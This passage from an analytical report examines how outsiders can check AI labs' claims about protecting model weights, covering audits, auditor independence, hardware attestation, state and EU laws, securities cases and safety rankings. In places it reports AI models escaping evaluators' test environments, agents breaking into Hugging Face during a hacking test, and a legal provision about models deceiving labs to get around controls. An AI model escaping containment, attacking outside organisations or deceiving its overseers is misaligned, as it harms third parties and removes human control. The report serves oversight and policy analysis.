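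Labs can include the unannounced attempt to steal a dummy file in an AAL-2 audit instead of waiting for AAL-3. Penetration testers already do similar work, and a dummy file exposes no secrets. Outsiders would probably learn more from the attempt than from another month of reading documents.

### When the lab pays or chooses its auditor

Financial auditing is the closest model for these audits, and its failures are the main warning. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They draw a similar lesson from the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, a plane for which regulators had let the company certify too much of its own work.

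One proposal is that lead auditors own no shares in the lab, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and keep audits separate from consulting. An auditor should also avoid depending on one client. Other professions consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. That limit is hard to meet in an industry with so few companies, since a firm that earned all its revenue equally from six labs would get about 17% from each. Large accounting and consulting firms could easily stay below the limit, but they have less experience with frontier models.

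Another solution is to take no money from labs. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. But an unpaid auditor still needs the lab's permission to return. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI pays no fee but still approves the staff, decides what else they may see and can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones outsiders know least about. But it will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

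Anthropic's terms with METR are more generous. Anthropic can't block publication, but it can redact material in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026).

A central body that chose and paid the auditors would deal with the problem more directly. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes one that would accredit and fund evaluators. The Gujarat experiment supports this idea, since pollution auditors there reported more truthfully under a system that included random assignment and central payment. The AAL scheme doesn't require independent funding until AAL-3.

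Close contact with a lab's staff can threaten auditors' independence, as money can. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who calls giving auditors desks inside a lab "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, also warns that auditors who go for drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. But Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Since that access can also make capture more likely, rotating the auditors would be a reasonable compromise.

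Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish its criticism.

### How quickly findings expire

A lab's systems change so often that an accurate finding can become misleading within days. For example, an auditor who had inspected Anthropic's contractor platforms every April could have missed almost all of the gap in the platforms' classifiers, because it occurred between one April and the next.

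Brundage and colleagues suggest basing the frequency of each check on how fast the system changes. An auditor might review governance and general security once or twice a year and again after a new model or serious incident, and use software to monitor settings continuously. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on and would lapse or drop to a lower level if one changed. The claim about copying weights might lapse if the lab opened a data centre, sent a copy to a cloud partner or created a new emergency account.

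It is hard to decide which changes to a lab's systems should suspend its audit certificate. If every software update did, people would ignore suspensions, but a lab that decided for itself would be tempted to report very few changes. Financial auditors have conventions about which errors matter, but AI auditors have not yet agreed on any. Until they do, an audit report should at least give the date of each check, so readers can give less weight to old ones.

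### Combining security and AI expertise

Few organisations know both how to break into a network and how a lab trains its models. Penetration testers asked to reach "the weights" might look only for the released model. An AI researcher would know that training also saves intermediate versions, called checkpoints, and that a late checkpoint may be almost as valuable to a thief. But the researcher might not notice that a badly configured cloud account makes all the checkpoints readable.

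Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole result. Information security already has plenty of experienced testers. If the lab hires them separately, the lead auditor should still see their findings and check that the two reviews together leave nothing out. Chiodo sets a higher standard, telling Krywko that nobody can audit a development role that has no counterpart on the audit team.

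The people who know these systems best often work at a lab or own shares in one. They could join an audit for a narrow technical task if they disclosed their holdings, but a lead auditor with shares would be much harder to justify. The shortage of independent experts also makes it tempting to let AI model evaluators sign off on network security, or security firms on model behaviour. An audit report should therefore name who examined each part.

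### The risks that auditors bring

Each auditor with access to a lab's systems is another person an attacker could bribe, deceive or hack. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to study these dangers for the think tank RUSI. They compare six kinds of access, from sending a model questions to entering the computing infrastructure, against seven risks. The risks include theft of the model, tampering with it, stolen credentials and access that persists after it should have ended. These risks are real, though Google supported the project and labs have an interest in emphasising the danger of outside access.

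Hurel and colleagues recommend established precautions, such as giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time, on the assumption that an attacker will eventually get in. They also specify whether the lab, the evaluator or both should be responsible for each precaution. Assigning responsibility this way would have been useful at Irregular, where neither the testing firm nor its clients made sure that dangerous tests were offline. The seven risks do not explicitly include a model escaping from an evaluator's test environment, which caused several incidents in 2026.

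Labs can borrow other precautions from company mergers, where small teams read a rival's secrets in a closed room and take no part in decisions that could exploit those secrets. An auditor can work on a monitored laptop at the lab's office, and different auditors can examine different systems. METR's team at Anthropic uses Anthropic's hardware and office space.

An audit of weight security needs less dangerous access than a study of how the model works, because the auditor has to read only the permissions, logs and settings around the weights, not the weights themselves. That information would still help someone plan a theft, so the lab should protect the auditor's notes almost as carefully as the weights. If the lab claims that no single employee can copy the weights, no single auditor should be able to either.

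### How outsiders can check a server's software

Hardware attestation lets an auditor check which software a server has loaded without entering the building. The manufacturer puts a secret key in a chip on the server and vouches for the key. When the server starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code, and signs it with the key. An outsider can verify the signature to confirm that the fingerprint came from a genuine chip.

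The fingerprint is useful only if the outsider knows which software it belongs to, so the company can publish each version of its software in a log that nobody can edit without leaving evidence. Researchers examine the published software, and users' devices do not connect to any server whose fingerprint is missing from the log.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Before sending a request, the device checks signed fingerprints of the servers' software against a public log, then encrypts the request so that only servers that pass can read it. To spy on one customer with special software, Apple would have to publish that software, or the customer's device would reject the server. Researchers can run the published software on a Mac, and Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. But it has released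 the source code of only some components, so studying the rest is much slower.

An AI lab could use the same method to show that its safeguards are running. Customers' software could refuse to connect unless the server proved that it had loaded the current classifiers. The fingerprint would have to cover settings as well as code, because a setting caused the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms. With a fingerprint that covered settings, the software on those platforms could have refused to connect on the first day.

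Attestation can't show whether people are honest. A bribed engineer could hide a flaw in an official release, and that release would appear in the log like any other. Publishing the release would give researchers a chance to find the flaw, but they might take months.

It also offers limited protection against someone inside the building. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from Intel server chips. The attack requires physical access to the machine, but it lets the attacker forge the signatures that outsiders rely on. Apple says that it photographs the components before sealing each server and that an outside observer monitors the process. Customers have to trust that account or send an inspector.

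Training clusters are the hardest to check. Apple's system works because each phone checks the servers whenever it sends a request, but no customer's device connects to a training cluster. Researchers also change the code on these clusters constantly, and a public log of it could reveal trade secrets. An auditor could check a private log instead. But even a perfect log covers only the machines that take part, so it can't reveal a forgotten copy of the weights on another server.

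Google and Meta have announced similar systems for some of their AI features, mainly to protect users' privacy. No frontier lab appears to let the public check the servers behind its main models in this way. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a related technique that uses a protected area of an Nvidia chip to hide the lab's model from the evaluator and the evaluator's test questions from the lab. Brundage and colleagues report that these trials used only small systems outside normal production.

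### Audits of labs by December 2026

As of early December 2026, no frontier lab appears to have announced a completed audit of its overall security. Accounting firms have finished SOC 2 examinations of particular products, and labs have hired penetration testers whose results remain private.

Anthropic has given outside evaluators more internal access than any other lab has. Six METR staff have roughly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and SecureBio, and has held early talks with Hugging Face (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). METR will publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, which could include some security questions. Accenture's announced work covers models, alignment and safeguards, but not the protection of model weights.

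Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. That is an average of at least $200 million a year from each, and an AAL-2 audit costs an estimated $1 million or more, so a lack of money should not prevent a security audit of Anthropic. But the size of the partnership raises doubts about Accenture's independence, especially because Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI.

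OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Transluce confirms that it does not have that level of access for its own six-week project, which examines the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. METR's work on OpenAI's internal monitoring was more closely related to security. *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI’s Internal Monitoring System* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes that work as a pilot exercise.

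OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for completing the audits. A company could meet it with a short study of one model. Outsiders should therefore ask each company to publish the audit's scope when it signs the contract, including whether the auditor may test who can copy the weights.

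## Legal duties to report, be audited and tell investors the truth

A lab that ignores the White House pledge risks little more than embarrassment. A law can make a false security claim expensive, which gives outsiders a reason to believe the labs that still make the claim. Suppose a badly secured lab would earn an extra $5 million by claiming that no single employee can copy its weights. If it has a 10% chance of being caught and fined $100 million, the lie would cost it $10 million on average, so it does better to say nothing. An honest lab can make the same claim at almost no cost. If the fine were only $1 million, the lie would cost $100,000 on average, so both labs would make the claim and customers would learn nothing from it.

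The chance of getting caught matters as much as the size of the fine. Audits, incident reports and whistleblowers raise that chance, while vague wording lowers it because nobody can prove that a lab doesn't "take security seriously". Punishing false statements could therefore make labs vaguer, unless the law also specifies what they have to disclose.

### Three state laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that kills more than 50 people. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, lists ten subjects the framework must address, including how the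 lab secures "unreleased model weights" against changes or transfer by insiders and outsiders.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect in January 2027 and contain nearly the same requirement. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly stricter than California's law, because a lab must describe "in detail" how it handles the subject, while in California it must describe only how it "approaches" it. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the framework required in Illinois must also cover how the lab makes sure that staff implement it.

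| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | Framework, changes to it, a report with each new model | The same, plus a list of registered developers | The same kinds of document, plus audit results under the law's publication rules |
| What only officials get | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | The same | The same, plus the audit reports submitted to the state |
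| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| First public summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

California's and New York's laws don't set a minimum level of security, so a lab could comply by publishing a framework with weak defences and following it. Americans for Responsible Innovation made this objection in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) and preferred New York's original bill, which required reasonable cybersecurity protections. New York then amended its law to follow California's approach. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

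Neither California nor New York defines "unreleased", so its meaning could be disputed. It most naturally refers to weights that the lab hasn't published, which would include those of commercial models such as Claude. But both laws require a lab to state a model's "release date" when it starts offering the model to others, so a lab could argue that a model on sale is no longer unreleased. That reading would defeat the purpose of the rule, because the weights of a model on sale are still valuable to thieves.

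### When a theft goes unreported

In California and New York, a lab has to report the theft of its weights only if the theft results in death or injury. A lab that discovered a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model would not have to report it under these laws until someone was hurt or killed. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* lists unauthorised access to weights among the events that Illinois labs must report, without mentioning injury. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's definitions as close to those in the other two states, so Illinois probably also requires death or injury.

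A similar gap can leave containment failures unreported. A lab must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test and injured nobody. Lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test is also a test designed to provoke an escape.

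The reports that labs submit are exempt from public records requests. California's annual summary will contain only anonymised totals. There are so few large developers that even a breakdown by type of incident might reveal which lab was involved.

### The ban on false statements

California and New York prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a lab manages it, or whether a large developer follows its own framework. This ban is the most useful part of the laws for outsiders because it applies to claims the public can read. It doesn't cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report overlooked the contractor platforms where classifiers were off, and a court would have to decide whether it was reasonable to publish the report without checking those platforms. A lab that keeps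 records of its checks has a much stronger defense than one that assumed its safeguards were running.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A lab with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in $1 million in less than an hour. Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties, and New York's law explicitly rules out private lawsuits based on it. A lawsuit by the state would still hurt a lab's reputation and could make internal documents public, which may deter labs more than the fine.

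Large developers must also publish any material change to their frameworks within 30 days, with a justification. When Anthropic removed some insiders from the threats its ASL-3 standard covers in 2025, it announced the change voluntarily. A lab that weakened a similar promise in its framework today would have to tell the public.

### The Illinois audits

From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor must get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The audit report must address whether the lab substantially complied with the law's framework requirements.

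Such an audit could show whether a lab keeps its published promises. But the auditor only has to reach a conclusion about compliance, and doesn't have to judge whether the promised controls would stop a criminal gang. A lab could therefore make its audits easier to pass by promising less.

DLA Piper (2026) reports that the Illinois law sets rules for auditors' independence and experience. The lab still hires the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. A draft federal bill, the "Great American AI Act", would have the government license and oversee the auditing organisations. This could keep out incompetent firms, but labs would still choose among the licensed ones. No other American state requires these audits, though Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme.

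### The EU's more detailed security code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta hasn't signed any of it. The Act still applies to companies that don't sign.

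The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires each signatory to name the attackers its defences are meant to stop, including insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. Anthropic's public ASL-3 standard is narrower because it leaves out some insiders. The public can't tell whether Anthropic has given European officials a broader goal than the one it published.

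The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, sets out measures for protecting unreleased weights. Labs should keep a registry of every device and location where they store weights, which would help prevent the forgotten copy RAND warned about. They should encrypt the weights, raise an alert if anyone copies them to an unmanaged device, and check at least every six months who is authorised to access them. They should also use sandboxes to stop models from copying themselves out. A lab may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

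Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it sends a report on the model's risks and defences to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing these rules. The report must explain how the security measures meet the stated goal and how far they match guidance such as RAND's. It must also include any available outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The lab may redact only what national security law requires. It normally updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

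The public gets much less, because labs publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their security. A European official may therefore be able to read the kind of caveats that Anthropic blacked out of its August report, while customers see a general description.

Under the Code, a lab must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. Such breaches include the theft of weights and cyberattacks by a model, and they count even if nobody is hurt. The lab must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These reports also go to officials.

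### Whether the AI Act covers escapes during testing

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. A regulation that took effect on August 10 sets out how the Commission can get access to models, appoint independent experts and run proceedings that may end in a fine (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026). According to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026), the Commission had sent questions about safety, security and training to more than 30 companies by late August.

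The Commission then looked more closely at OpenAI and Anthropic because their models had attacked outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The office formally asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

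The companies may have a strong legal defence. The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the incidents happened during tests. If this exemption covers the incidents, the Commission may have no power under the Act to penalise the labs for those tests, however carelessly they ran them.

People familiar with the matter counter that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Under the Code, labs are expected to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before launch, which supports a broad view of that duty. But the Code is voluntary and can't override an exemption in the Act. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". An attack on a real company does happen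 outside the laboratory, but the phrase was probably meant for deliberate trials, not accidents. The Commission's case would be stronger for any model that was already on sale when the lab tested it.

The Act allows fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, or $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue. If the Commission wins, labs will have a much stronger reason to make sure their claims about isolated test environments are true. If it loses because of the exemption, the public will know that one of the strictest AI laws doesn't cover some of the most dangerous tests.

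### SolarWinds and its security statement

Under American securities law, a company's web page about its security can be evidence of fraud. SolarWinds, which sells network management software, had a "Security Statement" on its website describing its password rules and limits on access. In December 2020 it disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in its software updates. The US government later linked the hackers to Russian intelligence.

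The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. The SEC alleged that employees knew the statement was wrong. For example, Brown had written in an internal presentation that the company's security left it "in a very vulnerable state for our critical assets".

In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds but let the fraud claim over the company's Security Statement continue. The judge found that the SEC had plausibly alleged that the statement contained false information about access controls and passwords. SolarWinds had written the statement for customers, but investors could read it too. The judge dismissed the claims about press releases and blog posts, treating their general praise of the company's security as sales talk. The judge also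 dismissed the claims about the company's formal risk warnings, because the warnings had told investors plainly that a serious attack could happen.

The ruling matters for AI labs because their trust pages closely resemble the SolarWinds statement. Courts can test a trust page's claims about particular controls, but they mostly can't test a promise of "industry-leading security."

The SEC dropped what remained of the case in November 2025 and can't bring it again. No court decided whether the statement was false. The SEC said the decision didn't necessarily reflect its view of other cases, but companies could reasonably conclude that regulators had become less likely to pursue such claims. Lawyers for private investors can still use the 2024 ruling in their arguments.

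### Zoom's encryption claim

Consumer law applies even to companies that don't sell shares to the public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them, and doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

In 2020 the FTC accused the video-meeting company Zoom of falsely advertising end-to-end encryption, which lets only the people in a meeting read its contents. Zoom held keys that could have let it see customers' meetings. The company settled without admitting the allegations and agreed to run a security programme, have an independent assessor check it every two years and stop misrepresenting its security.

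Zoom paid no fine, and two of the five commissioners objected to the settlement, partly because it gave users no compensation. The FTC usually can't impose a civil penalty for a first offence of this kind, but it can seek one if the company later breaks the settlement, for example by making another false claim.

Journalists and researchers had challenged Zoom's claim to offer end-to-end encryption before the FTC acted. They could check it because "end-to-end" has a definite technical meaning and they could study the app and the data it sent. Outsiders can't inspect how a lab stores its model weights in the same way, so an FTC case about weight security would probably need evidence from a breach, a leaked document or an insider.

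### Reading Anthropic's share-offering documents

The registration statement that Anthropic filed for its 2026 share offering is subject to stricter rules than its blog posts. If such a document contains a materially false statement, investors who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Damages depend on investors' losses and could far exceed a state fine. American companies' usual legal protection for forecasts doesn't apply to an initial public offering.

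These rules make a specific security claim in a prospectus more credible than the same claim elsewhere. They also encourage lawyers to replace specific claims with warnings. This table uses invented wording to show how a reader can sort the sentences.

| Wording in a filing | What would make it false or misleading |
|---|---|
| "Attackers may steal our model weights." | Very little, unless the company knows that someone already has |
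| "We maintain industry-leading security." | Very little, since courts often treat this as sales talk |
| "A second person approves every access to our weights." | One access without approval |
| "We know of no theft of our weights." | An earlier internal report of a theft |

A warning that security could fail is useful to investors, but it does little to distinguish a well-secured lab from a badly secured one because it is equally true of both. It can still mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 an appeals court let investors pursue a claim of this kind against Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its filings had reported no material change in its risks after Google found a bug that had exposed users' data. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Anthropic has already had leaks, intrusions and containment failures, so readers can check whether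 any warning it gives about such events mentions them.

A lab whose shares trade publicly in the United States must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, meaning important to investors. It must also describe each year how it manages cybersecurity risks. A theft of weights would very likely be material for a company whose main assets are its models, so the public could learn of the theft from a financial filing even if no state law required the lab to report it. The rule is less reliable for a conglomerate like Alphabet, which could argue that one stolen model hardly affects its overall business. It also doesn't help if the lab never notices the theft.

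### Insiders who contradict the company

Employees can know that a security claim is false long before an auditor or a court does. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company wasn't doing enough to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him the following year, accusing him of leaking information, and the public heard about the memo only afterwards. Aschenbrenner says the memo was a major reason for the firing, but OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to it.

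SB 53 now protects some employees who raise such concerns with the California attorney general, federal authorities, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the lab poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Since a materially false statement about the framework breaks the law, an engineer who knows that staff routinely skip a published approval rule could report it. If the lab punishes the engineer and a court finds that the report contributed to that decision, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

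The special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who guards the weights would probably qualify, but a researcher who came across an unprotected copy might not. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. The contractors who could have noticed Anthropic's missing classifiers worked through outside vendors, so the special protection may not have helped them. That protection also doesn't cover going to the press.

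New York's amended law has no comparable section, while Illinois adds duties on internal reporting. In Europe, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter asked in 2025 for a dedicated whistleblower channel, and the AI Office now has one. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission promises to treat reports confidentially. In the United States, the SEC also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million.

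### What the public can use

Officials get the most detailed security evidence, especially through the European model reports. The public gets the lab's own statements, which are more useful than ordinary marketing if they are specific and the lab could be sued over them. An outsider can save each version of a lab's framework, compare it with the lab's trust page and share-offering documents, and look for promises that appear in one but not another. If a lab describes a control on its website but leaves it out of its prospectus, it is worth asking why.

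Officials' private knowledge helps the public only if the officials act on it. A regulator's silence may mean that a lab's security is good, or that nobody has had time to read the report. This is one reason the Code's drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

Regulators could publish more without helping attackers. The AI Office could state whether each lab's report arrived on time, whether the lab's security goal covers threats from insiders and whether the report contained an outside security review. New York's new AI office can already consider requiring labs to publish more information, including after a critical safety incident, and could use that power to make them publish dated lists of incidents.

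## Do safety rankings measure security?

Few outsiders have time to compare a lab's framework with its trust page and its prospectus, so many will turn to the safety rankings that several organisations publish. Anthropic leads two of the main ones. This would suggest that its model weights are the hardest to steal only if the rankings measured security, or if labs that do well on safety also tend to be well secured.

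### The halo effect

A halo effect occurs when a rater's opinion of one quality influences their ratings of others. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after studying how army officers rated their men. Officers who rated a man's physique highly also tended to rate his intelligence and leadership highly, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.39 respectively (0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). Thorndike thought these correlations were too high to reflect the men's actual qualities.

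But strong men might really have been better leaders. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson avoided this problem in a 1977 experiment. They had 118 students each watch one of two filmed interviews with the same teacher, who had a European accent and acted warmly in one film and coldly in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found the teacher's looks and accent appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students denied that liking or disliking the teacher had affected these ratings.

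With AI labs, the equivalent mistake would be to raise one's estimate of a lab's security too much because one admires its safety research. Some increase would be reasonable if labs with good research also tend to have good security. Suppose a reader thinks a lab has a 30% chance of being well secured, and that admired research is 1.5 times as common among well-secured labs as among other labs. Learning that the lab's research is admired should then raise the estimate to 39%. A reader who raises it to 60% is assuming a likelihood ratio of 3.5, and the extra 21 points come from the halo effect. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ratio.

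There are therefore three separate questions: whether the people who rate labs confuse safety research with security, whether their readers do, and whether labs that are strong in one tend to be strong in the other.

### What the AI Safety Index grades

The most detailed ranking is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its summer edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains.

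| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B- | B- |
| Overall score (A+ is 4.3) | 37 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |

Meta came fourth with a score of 1.32, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI's overall grade is a C on the scorecard but a C+ in the text, which is closer to its score.

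The institute's staff collected evidence until June 3, 2026, about six weeks before Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. They used system cards, research papers, company policies, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

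Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They were sensible choices for a safety index, but none of their biographies describes a specialist in computer security. Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Sharon Li are computer scientists who work on AI safety and reliability. Tegan Maharaj studies responsible AI and ecological risk, Robert Trager works on international governance, and Yi Zeng heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation.

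The institute says it "cannot assess" practices such as investment in protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose them. Instead, it looks at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. But a company could carefully test how well its model hacks other networks while leaving its own poorly defended.

### How the index treats containment

The index comes closest to measuring weight security in its "risk treatment" indicator, which covers containment, safeguards on deployed models, evidence that models are safe, and continued monitoring. It defines containment as "controlling access to AI models", which could include keeping thieves out. But the grading sheet the experts received describes what companies promise in their policies and doesn't report any attempt to steal the weights.

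For Google DeepMind, the sheet lists the RAND security level recommended for each kind of dangerous capability. It adds that the company follows RAND's goals and principles but not the concrete measures in the report. Experts praised this mapping of capabilities to security levels, although it shows only which attackers Google thinks it should be able to stop. For Anthropic, the sheet records a plan to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For xAI, it lists safety training, instructions to the model, and input and output filters, none of which would stop someone from copying the weights.

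Containment also has very little effect on the overall grade. The experts chose their own weights within each domain, but if they weighted every indicator equally, risk treatment would make up one quarter of one sixth of the overall score, or about 4%. If containment were a third of that, going from the worst possible containment mark to the best would raise a company's overall score by about 0.06 points, compared with Anthropic's 0.38-point lead over OpenAI.

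Two other entries are easy to mistake for evidence of security. The indicator "Bug Bounties for System Vulnerabilities" mainly covers flaws in model behaviour, such as jailbreaks, rather than ordinary software flaws. xAI's bounty pays up to $20,000 for critical software flaws and usually resolves reports within about three weeks, but it excludes model behaviour, so it should count for little on this indicator. Anthropic's pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, which is the kind of flaw the indicator covers.

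The grading sheet on fine-tuning (further training that customers can do themselves) has the entry "Frontier model weights protected" for six of the nine companies. The entry means only that the company hasn't published the weights of its best models. A lab could get the same entry even if any competent criminal could break into the server where it keeps its weights.

### An uneven list of incidents

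The index's record of major incidents includes some security failures. It describes DeepSeek's open database and a breach at Mistral, where hackers said they had taken 450 repositories of source code and training data. Mistral confirmed the breach but said its core systems and user data were unaffected.

Anthropic's entry covers attackers' misuse of its coding agent and the alleged use of its model in a military strike. It leaves out the company's leaks that spring, although all of them were public when the institute stopped collecting evidence. A halo effect could explain this pattern, if researchers who admired a lab's safety work did not think to look for its security failures.

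A simpler explanation is that the institute was looking for cases where an AI product caused or could have caused serious harm, and a source code leak may not have seemed serious enough. The list also leaves out xAI's leaked key and the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI. Since xAI received a failing grade, admiration for its safety work can't explain why its leak is missing. The list looks more incomplete than biased, and it isn't a sound basis for comparing how often labs suffer break-ins.

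### SaferAI scores what policies promise

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, scores containment separately. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated twelve companies' safety policies on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%.

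Amazon scored highest on containment measures, which include protection against theft. It scored 74% on these, but only 18% overall. Its policy has nearly three pages on security and names particular encryption standards. Microsoft scored 49% on containment, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, Meta 10%, and xAI and the South Korean company Naver 0%. A separate criterion measured how clearly each company defined the level of security it needed. Google DeepMind scored 75% on this and OpenAI 10%.

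These scores are evidence that the raters did not simply reward companies they admired. A strong halo would have pushed a company's scores closer together, as it did with Thorndike's officers. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said in 2025 that Google had scored comparatively low, despite some good safety research, because its policies made few solid commitments. Google DeepMind told TIME that such reports did not account for all its safety work.

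Google's complaint points to a real limitation, because Stelling and colleagues read only the policies. They acknowledge that a company with strong defences and a short policy could score below one that writes detailed promises and breaks them. They also checked only whether a policy described a process, not whether the process was any good. xAI scored zero because its policy offered no detail beyond "appropriate information security standards", and Amazon's 74% reflects what its policy described, not the share of attackers it would stop.

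The ratings also date from before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, came third overall and scored 90% for defining the security it needed, the best result on that criterion. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's policy, so readers have reason to be cautious about that score.

### AI Lab Watch set a much higher bar

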